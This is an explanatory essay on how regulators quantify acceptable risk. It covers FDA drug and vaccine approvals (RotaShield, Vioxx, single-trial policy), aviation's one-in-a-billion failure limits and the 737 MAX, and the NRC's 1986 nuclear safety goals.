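The designers expected only about eight cases of intussusception in the first 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless. They decided beforehand which results would count as safe enough. An independent board would compare the two groups throughout the trial and could stop it once the vaccinated group had significantly more cases. At the end, the data had to rule out a more than tenfold increase in risk, so the entire 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to be at or below 10. This limit was stricter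 than it sounds, because with eight cases the vaccinated group could have no more than four. If the result was unclear, Merck would add infants in groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000.

In simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of passing. A vaccine as risky as RotaShield had an 85% to 91% chance of triggering the rule for stopping the trial early, depending on the estimate of RotaShield's risk. RotaTeq passed, and so did Rotarix, a rival vaccine from GlaxoSmithKline tested on a similar scale. The FDA approved RotaTeq in 2006.

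Both vaccines turned out to carry a small risk of intussusception. Studies in several countries found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to *Childhood Intussusception*. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused less than one extra case among the roughly 35,000 infants who received it in the RotaTeq trial, too few for any analysis to detect. Goldman (2011) cautions that the old and new vaccines' risks are hard to compare directly because doctors gave the vaccines differently and the safety data differ. Still, the risk from the newer vaccines appears to be several times lower. By 2020, more than 100 countries were using rotavirus vaccines. Health authorities had rejected a risk of about 10 in 100,000 and accepted one of 1 or 2 in 100,000 without announcing a limit between them.

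It is less clear whether RotaShield should have been withdrawn at all. The United States had about 4 million births a year, so vaccinating every infant would have caused around 400 bowel obstructions annually while preventing a large share of the 50,000 hospital stays. A National Academies committee that later used the choice as a case study pointed out that the vaccine can cause harm only if it stays on sale, whereas some children suffer from the disease either way. An official who considered only side effects would therefore overlook most of the illness at stake.

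The case for keeping the vaccine was much stronger in poor countries. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) contrasts the 1 in 10,000 risk of obstruction with the roughly 500,000 children a year whom rotavirus was killing in Africa and Asia. CDC's figure of 600,000 deaths, divided by some 130 million births a year worldwide, is about 460 deaths per 100,000 children. A vaccine that prevented half of these deaths would save 230 children for every 10 in whom it caused an obstruction. Even if all 10 died for lack of surgery, the vaccine would prevent far more deaths than it caused.

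That calculation assumes that the vaccine would have worked well enough in poor countries and caused obstructions there at about the American rate. Its successors were less effective in Africa and Asia, where they prevented 50% to 64% of severe cases. Health ministers would also have had to explain why their children should receive a vaccine that American doctors had stopped using. *Eliminating risk*, a conference paper, treats the episode as an example of American decisions shaping health policy in places where circumstances called for a different choice.

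The next rotavirus vaccines became available seven years later. The withdrawal did not cause every rotavirus death in that time, since poor countries usually get new vaccines late, and the World Health Organization did not recommend rotavirus vaccination for all children until 2009. But the death toll was so large that if the withdrawal caused even a small share of it, those deaths would outweigh the harm that RotaShield did.

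### Vioxx

Doctors noticed the danger from RotaShield partly because bowel obstruction is rare in young infants and tended to follow soon after a dose, but heart attacks in older people attract less attention. Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions, in 1999, after trials in about 5,000 patients. It was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In a trial of about 8,000 patients reported in 2000, those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the FDA and the company did not agree on new label warnings until April 2002.

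Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after a placebo-controlled trial, meant to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon, found more heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking it. The rate was 1.5 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.8 on the placebo. David Graham, a safety official at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

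An extra 7 cases per 1,000 patients a year is well above 1 in 1,000, so this was not one of the rare side effects that E1 leaves aside. But among 100 patients followed for a year, the expected number of cases would have been between one and two on Vioxx and just under one on the placebo. The rule of three does not help either, because it applies only when testers see no cases, and some older patients will have heart attacks whatever they take. E1 does warn that trials may need to be larger if a drug could add to a harm that is already common, but that warning helps only if someone already suspects the harm.

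Before 2007, the FDA could threaten to withdraw approval of a drug already on sale, but otherwise it mostly had to negotiate. The FDA Amendments Act of that year let it require new studies after approval, order changes to safety labels, and impose conditions on how doctors prescribe a risky drug. Congress also told the agency to build a system that searches insurance claims and medical records for signs of harm, so that it would depend less on reports from doctors.

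### How approvals have held up

Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and safety announcements by the FDA. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 medicines, or 32%, had at least one such event. There were 123 events in all:

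- 61 new boxed warnings
- 59 safety announcements
- 3 withdrawals

The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. According to KQED, the withdrawn drugs were Bextra (a painkiller related to Vioxx), Zelnorm (for irritable bowel syndrome) and Raptiva (for psoriasis). Vioxx is not counted because the FDA approved it before 2001.

Only three of the 222 approved medicines were withdrawn, which suggests that the FDA seldom made a mistake serious enough to reverse. But a third of them carried an important risk that the agency had not known about, or had underestimated, when it approved them. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind approvals involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, so later discoveries are to be expected. It is also hard to say what the right share would be, because a regulator could reduce it either by demanding larger trials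 or by monitoring medicines less closely after approval.

Safety events were about twice as common among medicines that had received accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumour. They were also more common among medicines approved close to the agency's deadline. Fast review alone does not seem to explain these events, because medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer of them than others, perhaps because the evidence for those medicines was clearer.

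*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 (69%) had a later safety action. This newer figure looks worse than Downing and colleagues' partly because it includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which they left out. Those additions affected 33 of the drugs. Only six received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

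### The cost of caution

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since the law passed. Peltzman used sales figures to estimate how much patients had gained from new drugs before 1962, and how much they had wasted on ones that did not work. He found that the waste had been small, because doctors soon stopped prescribing useless drugs, and that the law had not reduced it much. He estimated that consumers lost as much from the law as they would have from a 5 to 10% tax on all their prescriptions.

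Critics questioned both parts of this calculation. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, which had no such law, though by less, so the law was probably not the only cause. Sales are a doubtful measure of whether a drug works, since patients often recover on their own and doctors may credit the prescription. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962 and found that more than 1,000 were not effective for their claimed uses. Peltzman was probably right that the law delayed or prevented some useful medicines, but his estimate of the net loss assumes that the market could identify the useless ones.

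A regulator also has reasons of its own to be cautious. Journalists can find the victims of a bad drug, whereas the harm from blocking a good one is hard to see, as Wildavsky noted. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), from the free-market think tank FEE, calls this hidden harm an "invisible graveyard". People make the same argument about delaying automated cars. The incentive is real, but whether the FDA is too strict in a given case depends on how the harm of a wrong approval compares with the harm of a wrong rejection.

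### Setting the standard of proof by disease

A trial conventionally allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass by luck, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) try to calculate the false-approval rate that would minimise total harm to patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) give the details in an earlier version of the work.

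In the model, a drug is equally likely, before the trial, to have side effects but no benefit or to improve patients' results by a fixed amount, one-eighth of a standard deviation. Approving a useless drug exposes future patients to its side effects, while rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. To compare these harms, Montazerhodjat and Lo use American data on death and disability to score each on a scale from 0 to 1. Side effects score 0.07 for every drug, while pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They multiply the harm of a wrong decision by the number of people with the disease. Larger trials make errors less likely but delay good drugs and expose more volunteers to bad ones, so they choose the size of the trial and the pass mark together.

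For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark follows from a short formula. Let c be the harm of the disease divided by the harm of the side effects, and let D be the gap between the average score of a good drug and that of a useless one, measured in standard errors. The total harm from wrong decisions is then proportional to the chance of a false approval plus c times the chance of a false rejection. Setting the derivative to zero gives a pass mark of

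D/2 − ln(c)/D

If the two harms are equal, c is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the pass mark lies halfway between the two kinds of drug. The pass mark is lower for worse diseases.

For pancreatic cancer, c is 0.71/0.07, or about 10. The best trial under the model has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes D about 2.83. The pass mark is then about 0.6 standard errors, compared with the conventional 1.96, and a useless drug has an almost 28% chance of exceeding it. For prostate cancer, c is below 1 and the best false-approval rate is 1.2%, which is stricter than the usual standard. The 2019 version gives false-approval rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

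The general conclusion is hard to dispute, because a single standard of proof for every disease treats wrongly rejecting a drug as equally harmful to someone who is dying and someone with a mild illness. The specific numbers are much less certain, partly because Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all drugs entering these trials work. If only one in ten did, the best false-approval rate for pancreatic cancer would fall from 28% to about 8%, with the trial size unchanged. If regulators kept the 28% standard in that case, more than two-thirds of the drugs they approved would not work.

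The severity scores are also averages. Many men live for years with slow-growing prostate cancer, which lowers the disease's average score to 0.05, but a man whose cancer has spread has a very different disease and might reasonably want a different standard. The model also covers only drugs that may not work and assumes a single typical level of side effects, so it would not have helped anyone decide about an effective vaccine with an unknown risk of bowel obstruction.

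### Fewer trials since 2025

The traditional American standard required two successful trials, so a useless drug could be approved only if it passed both by chance. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) put the chance of a false approval at 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two. Writing as senior FDA officials, they nevertheless announced in February 2026 that the agency would by default accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from related drugs. Congress had permitted this in 1997, and the FDA already did it often, especially for cancer. The agency can still ask for a second trial, for example if the way the drug works is poorly understood.

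Prasad and Makary argue that the old calculation applies to inert substances, whereas companies now usually know much about a drug's biology before they test it. They also point out that repeating a badly designed trial does not fix it, and that a main trial can cost $30 million to $150 million.

How much protection is lost depends on what share of the drugs entering these trials work. Suppose a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If half of the candidates work, about 3% of the drugs that pass a single trial will be useless. If one in ten works, the figure is 20%, compared with less than 1% after two trials. The confirmatory evidence therefore has to screen out weak candidates reliably. But requiring two trials would also mean rejecting 19% of the working drugs, compared with 10% for one trial.

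A second trial also adds to what the FDA knows about safety. If no patient suffers a particular harm, halving the number of patients doubles the lowest rate of that harm that the data can rule out. Prasad and Makary say that the FDA is starting to collect more data on products already in use, but this would reveal some harms only after more people had taken the drug. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that Prasad and Makary gave no evidence for their prediction of a surge in drug development. Former FDA officials interviewed for *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

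In January 2026 the FDA also published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, in which researchers combine new results with what they already knew. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the agency's description of this earlier knowledge as pre-study information instead of subjective belief. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment that the first method the draft proposes for setting a pass mark is to keep the false-approval rate at a chosen level. If that level is the conventional 2.5% however promising the earlier evidence is, using that evidence loses much of its advantage.

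The FDA has been most willing to accept limited evidence for rare diseases. In September 2025 it said that for some genetic diseases, generally those with fewer than 1,000 patients in the United States, a single trial without a comparison group could be enough if other evidence supported it. On 23 February 2026 it issued draft guidance on treatments designed for individual patients, such as a gene-editing therapy that corrects one child's mutation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that, under this approach, a convincing account of how the treatment acts on the cause of the disease makes up for some of the missing trial data.

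Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, warns that there may be little safety data on such treatments when the FDA approves them. If five patients receive one and none is seriously harmed, the true risk of serious harm could still be as high as 45%. That risk may be worth accepting for a child who would otherwise die within months, and waiting for data from 1,500 patients would mean nobody ever received the treatment.

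## One in a billion: failure limits for civil aircraft

The rules for airliners set a numerical limit on risk, which the FDA has avoided doing for medicines. Before an airliner carries paying passengers, its manufacturer must show that any system failure likely to destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure grew out of British regulators' work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. The regulators could start from accident records for ordinary jet airliners, which had been flying since the 1950s, but they had none for an aircraft like Concorde.

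### Where the number comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that advises manufacturers on how to comply with its rules, gives the derivation:

1. In the 1960s British regulators put the chance of a severe accident at about 1 in a million per flight hour.
2. They estimated that hazards in the design of an aircraft's systems caused about 10% of severe accidents. All system failures together should therefore cause fewer than 1 in 10 million per hour.
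3. Adding up every hazard on Concorde proved impractical, so they then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic. Sharing the 1 in 10 million equally among them gives each a limit of 1 in a billion per hour.

The accident rate came from experience, although the regulators rounded it to a power of ten. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 failures were an assumption made for convenience. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, as many as the regulators had attributed to all causes.

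Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, reaches the same number from a different starting point. He puts the 1970s accident rate at about four per million hours and attributes a tenth of those accidents to systems, or four per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to be safer, so they set a target of one per 10 million and divided it by 100. The two accounts start from accident rates that differ by a factor of four, which suggests that the limit is meaningful only to the nearest power of ten. The FAA treats it that way and may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

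The FAA adopted the British approach in its 1982 guidance. The guidance sets a limit for each class of failure, with stricter limits for failures with worse consequences.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope reliably, or a few people die | 1 in 10 million |
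| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Engineers must classify a failure before they know which limit applies. They rely on judgement, and also run tests when the effects are complicated.

### Fail-safe design

Aircraft designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and design the aircraft to survive that failure. This approach, called fail-safe design, is older than the numerical limits. A part that fails once in a trillion hours is still unacceptable if its failure alone would cause a crash. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would agree they will not happen, but it does not let manufacturers justify the exception with probabilities.

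Designers provide backups, keep them physically apart, warn the crew when something fails and leave margins for the unexpected. Calculating failure probabilities supplements this work. The FAA says that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The probability limits are for judging individual failures, and only those whose frequency engineers can estimate from data. The FAA says they are not its goals or expectations for accident rates.

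The numerical limits leave out two important sources of danger. Engineers cannot credibly estimate how often design mistakes will cause complex software to fail, so the FAA asks for a disciplined development process instead, with stricter checks for more critical functions. The agency also considers it infeasible to calculate how often pilots will make errors. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response is not too demanding, a manufacturer can assume that the crew will respond correctly.

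### How a shared cause defeats redundancy

Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and can fly safely with either one. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour of flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the limit.

If 1% of pump failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fluid, the chance of losing both in an hour is about 1% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 million. This is a hundred times the limit, although neither pump has become less reliable. To meet the limit, no more than about 1 in 11,000 pump failures could have a shared cause, and no realistic test would be long enough to confirm that.

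The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under the fail-safe rule, their shared cause must then not be catastrophic, however rare it is. The circular lists causes to look for, including fires, loss of power, maintenance errors and sensors that supply several systems. But the rule doesn't protect against a shared cause that nobody has thought of.

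A hidden failure can also undermine the calculation. If the second pump is a backup that engineers check only every 1,000 hours, there is up to a 1% chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it. The chance of losing both pumps in the next hour is again as high as 1 in 10 million. Until 2024, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), American rules did not prevent the agency from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one other could cause a catastrophe. The new rule requires manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where practical and to limit how long the rest can go undetected. To meet the one-in-a-billion limit with these pumps, engineers would have to check the backup about every ten hours.

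### What the accident record shows

Nobody can test a system for billions of hours before approving it, but the world's airliners together eventually fly that long. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) records 516 fatal accidents in 712 million flight hours for Western-built jets from 1959 to 2003. That is 0.7 per million hours, so the British starting figure was about right.

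The 10% estimate also holds up fairly well. Investigators established the main cause of 136 of the accidents that destroyed aircraft between 1994 and 2003. They blamed the aircraft for 19 of these, or 14%, and the crew for 84. Airlines made about 169 million flights in that decade. At two hours each, the average for 2003, those flights total about 340 million hours, so faults in the aircraft destroyed about 0.6 aircraft per 10 million hours. If such faults also caused 14% of the 50 losses with no established cause, the rate rises to about 0.8, which is still below the British target of one.

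These categories are imprecise. Faults in "the aircraft" include those in engines and structure as well as systems, which makes the systems look worse than they are. But if a system fails and the pilots then make a mistake, investigators may blame the pilots.

Safety has improved a great deal since then. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) extends the record to the end of 2025. Subtracting the earlier totals from its figures leaves about 129 fatal accidents in 1,257 million hours. That is about one per 10 million hours from all causes, the rate the British regulators had allowed for system failures alone.

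This supports the overall target but not the limit for any particular failure. Western-built jets have flown about 2 billion hours since 1959. If every one had been prone to the same failure, at exactly the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, it would have happened about twice.

### Downer's explanation

Downer finds this good record puzzling because he thinks the calculations behind it cannot be reliable. For example, the FAA has testers fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into an engine to check whether it can survive bird strikes, but specialists still disagree about which birds to use, how many and at what speed.

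His explanation is that regulators rely mainly on the records of earlier aircraft. They check that the changes in a new model will not make it less reliable, and then expect it to perform about as well as its predecessors. This works only if new airliners closely resemble old ones, which he calls design stability. Manufacturers waited for decades of military experience before introducing composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, in which electronic signals carry the pilot's commands, even though both promised to save fuel.

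Design stability also keeps the lessons of past accidents useful. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of their windows. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such a specific lesson remains useful only while manufacturers keep building the same kind of aircraft, so Downer doubts that nuclear regulators can copy aviation's success.

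The FAA is more open about this than Downer suggests. Its circular says that a good service record on similar aircraft may be enough to show that a simple, conventional system meets even the limit for catastrophic failures. For complex systems, the manufacturer has to establish the similarity rigorously.

### Concorde

Downer's main evidence is Concorde. It cruised at more than twice the speed of today's airliners, which required an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a movable nose so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* recounts how a strip of titanium on a Paris runway set off a chain of failures in one of them in 2000, killing 113 people. Downer adds that Concorde's engines shared housings, an arrangement that contributed to the accident and that the rules forbid in other airliners.

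He puts Concorde at about 50,000 flights and the Boeing 737 at 232 million over the same period. Boeing publishes the number of aircraft lost and the loss rate for each type, and dividing the losses by the rate gives quite different flight totals.

| Aircraft, to the end of 2003 | Flights | Aircraft lost | Losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, using Downer's count | 50,000 | 1 | 20 |
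| Concorde, using Boeing's figures | 88,000 | 1 | 11.4 |
| Boeing 737 | At most 110 million | 89 | At least 0.8 |
| All Western-built jets | 430 million | 708 | 1.65 |

By Boeing's figures, Concorde's loss rate was about seven times the average for all jets and up to 14 times that of the 737, so Downer's conclusion that it was roughly ten times less reliable still holds after the correction. But the rate depends on a single crash, before which it was zero. With one loss in 88,000 flights, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 63 losses per million flights, which includes the average for all jets. An aircraft of average safety would have had about a 1 in 7 chance of at least one loss in that many flights.

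The average is also a high standard for a 1960s aircraft, because it includes much newer designs. Boeing's 707, one of the first successful jet airliners, had about 9 aircraft losses per million flights.

### Innovations that went well

A stronger objection to Downer is that some major innovations have coincided with better safety. Airbus' *Hull Losses* attributes the long fall in losses to new technology in each generation of aircraft, along with gradual improvement. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. According to Boeing, the A320 and its close relatives have had fewer than 0.1 fatal losses per million flights, compared with 0.27 for the more traditional 737s of the same period.

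Downer could reasonably reply that fly-by-wire already had a long military record, and that A320s have done more of their flying in recent years, when all airliners have been safer. But he has no independent way to measure how new a design is, so he can always describe a successful innovation as a small one. For example, when other researchers found that many aviation engineers regard composites as a radical change, Downer took this as a sign of how conservative the industry is.

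The record of the Boeing 787, which uses composites heavily, is not yet conclusive. Boeing lists no losses for the 787, but it excludes the June 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171 because the cause was still undetermined when the company compiled the figures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, a new version of a familiar airliner, entered service in 2017, half a century after the first 737 flew. Boeing had fitted larger engines and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, the company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS acted on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (INFORMS, 2019).

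According to *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020), a MAX crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were less than four months old. In each case, false readings from the sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the fail-safe rule would have prohibited MCAS from depending on one sensor. The rules allow a major failure to result from a single fault and to happen as often as once in 100,000 hours, and they require less detailed analysis of it.

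The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moved the tail. Federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. In 2020, a congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. It also found that Boeing had not told the FAA.

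Boeing's simulator tests reproduced how MCAS would move the tail, but not the faulty sensor that might trigger it. In the accidents, the sensor's false readings also set off a stall warning that shook the controls, along with alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots were the backup for MCAS, but the same faulty sensor that triggered the software also made it harder for them to respond. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong, although they were consistent with the industry's guidelines.

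The failure's classification greatly affected how often it was allowed to happen. Naked Capitalism's *Ship the Airplane* (2020) gives the MAX a rate of 3.08 fatal crashes per million flights at that time, which implies about 650,000 flights, or roughly 1.3 million hours. In that time, the limit for a major failure would have allowed about 13 unwanted activations, and the limit for a catastrophic failure about 0.001. Only three are known: the two that ended in crashes, and one on the Jakarta aircraft the day before it crashed, when the crew recovered. The failure was therefore rarer than the limit for its class, and the mistake was in judging how serious its consequences would be.

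Two crashes with the same cause are also much better evidence than Concorde's single crash. If the MAX had been as safe as other 737s, which had 0.23 fatal crashes per million flights, the chance of two or more crashes in 650,000 flights would have been about 1%.

The FAA did not enforce its own standard once it knew about the problem. Under its rules, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if it is not expected to happen even once in the life of all aircraft of that type. Soon after the first 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The agency told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The second crash happened about four months after the first.

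### What changed afterwards

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare two sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. The next month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. It also required the agency to make manufacturers document certain failures more clearly, along with how quickly they expect pilots to respond.

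The FAA put that last instruction into effect in its 2024 circular. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to control a failure should now verify that:

- the aircraft will actually give the warning;
- pilots will recognise it;
- they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time.

The manufacturer should consult pilots and specialists in human behaviour, and consider what happens if the crew responds late, wrongly or not at all. The circular also says a pilot's response is no substitute for good design.

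These changes address the main errors in the assessment of MCAS, but manufacturers still cannot calculate the chance that a crew will make a mistake. Once they have completed the checks, they may still assume that the pilots will respond correctly. The rule that accompanied the circular mainly concerns hidden failures, and its origins predate the MAX. An expert group recommended the approach in 2010, and European regulators adopted similar requirements in January 2020.

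Vincent points out that nobody systematically checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment remain true throughout an aircraft's life, although investigators may revisit them after an accident. He proposes that manufacturers update each assessment continuously, using the large amounts of data that modern aircraft record in flight.

By the end of 2025, the MAX's rate had fallen to 0.27 fatal losses per million flights, because it had flown millions more without another fatal crash. It came close to a fatal accident in January 2024, when a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX soon after take-off. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, notes that people would probably have died if anyone had been sitting next to it. Workers had left out the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. No calculation of system failures would have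 predicted this, because the FAA's method assumes that the factory builds each aircraft to the approved design.

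## How the United States set safety goals for nuclear reactors

American regulators licensed nuclear power plants for almost thirty years before they stated how much risk they considered acceptable. The country's first commercial plant opened in 1957, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, when about 100 reactors were running. A safety goal is a level of safety that a regulator aims for and uses to judge its rules, without making it a condition of each licence. By 1986 the NRC had far more operating experience than British regulators had with Concorde, but almost none of it involved severe accidents. Three Mile Island was the only American commercial plant where much of the core had melted.

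### Licensing without numbers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress left the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to define the term. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, explains that engineers at the time could not calculate how likely a reactor accident was. Instead, they chose hypothetical accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about how each would unfold, and used the results as an upper bound on the harm to the public. Regulators also required several layers of protection, an approach engineers call defence in depth, so that people would still be safe if one layer failed. These layers included a containment building around the reactor and a site away from large towns.

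A plant that followed these rules still carried some risk, because an accident could be worse than the ones its designers had assumed. The regulators accepted this risk although nobody had estimated how large it was.

### The first numbers

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by a curve that set the acceptable frequency of an accident against its consequences, measured by how much radioactive iodine-131 escaped. Small releases could happen fairly often, but large ones had to be very rare. General Atomics, an American reactor company, later drew similar curves, including one for property damage that required an accident ten times as costly to be ten times as rare.

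Such a curve covers both minor leaks and disasters with one rule. But if a regulator checks each possible accident separately, a plant's total risk can be high even though every accident falls just under the curve, because there can be many of them. Aviation regulators handled the same problem by assuming that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures.

In 1973 the American regulatory staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year. They counted an accident as serious if it exposed someone to more than 25 rem over the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. A whole-body dose of 25 rem is too low to cause radiation sickness. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, independent experts who advise the NRC, proposed the same frequency for an accident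 about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. The 1973 proposal was much stricter because it applied to far smaller accidents.

Neither number was much use until someone could estimate the frequency of accidents that had never happened. The NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* supplied a method. It was an early probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the chances of individual failures to calculate the chance of an accident and its consequences.

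Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the emergency cooling fails in 1 of every 100 such breaks. This sequence damages the core once in 100,000 reactor-years. If the containment fails in 1 of every 10 of those accidents, radioactive material escapes once in a million reactor-years. To estimate deaths, analysts model the weather, the number of people nearby and how quickly they leave. They repeat the calculation for every sequence they can think of and add up the results.

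The total leaves out any accident sequence nobody has thought of. It is also too low if the pipe break and the cooling failure can share a cause, such as an earthquake. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the risk from reactors, but the NRC still had to decide whether people should accept it.

### From Three Mile Island to a trial

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and about half of its core melted. The containment kept in most of the radioactive material. A presidential commission and a separate NRC inquiry both told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. The advisory committee recommended numerical goals in May 1979 and proposed a trial set in October 1980.

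For each kind of risk, the committee wanted a limit above which a plant would be unacceptable and a lower level as the goal. For cancer deaths, the limit was 10 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more electricity than a large reactor produces in a year, and the goal was 2. Estimates of deaths from coal pollution for the same amount of electricity ranged from 10 to 200, so the limit for a nuclear plant was about the same as the lowest estimate for coal.

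The limits for early deaths, from radiation sickness soon after an accident, were five times stricter. The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people by raising the number of early deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2. One accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents that each killed one person would count as 1,000.

Another proposed goal was to keep accidents that melted a large part of the fuel to less than one in 10,000 reactor-years. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that such accidents would be much rarer, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance of a large release of radioactive material once the fuel had melted. The Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the industry, also arrived at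 1 in 10,000, but it started from the aim that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should happen no more than about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have.

The NRC published draft goals in 1982 and a revised version in 1983, which it tested for two years. During the trial, the staff could not use the goals to license plants, and nobody could argue about them in licensing hearings. The staff checked whether the goals would have led to the same results as several past decisions. They generally would have, but according to the NRC's history, the answer depended on how the staff applied the goals, how they treated uncertainty, and how much weight they gave to other considerations. Because the trial only compared the goals with existing practice, it could not show whether the calculated risks were right.

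### The 1986 goals

The final policy sets two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear power should not significantly add to the risks to life and health of any member of the public. The second is that its risks to society as a whole should be comparable to or lower than those of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

To judge whether plants met these goals, the Commission adopted two numerical health objectives. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. About 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, and about 1 in 500 died of cancer, so the permitted additions were about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

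| Cause of death | Background risk per year | Permitted addition per year | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million | Those within 1 mile of the plant |
| Cancer | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 | Those within 10 miles of the plant |

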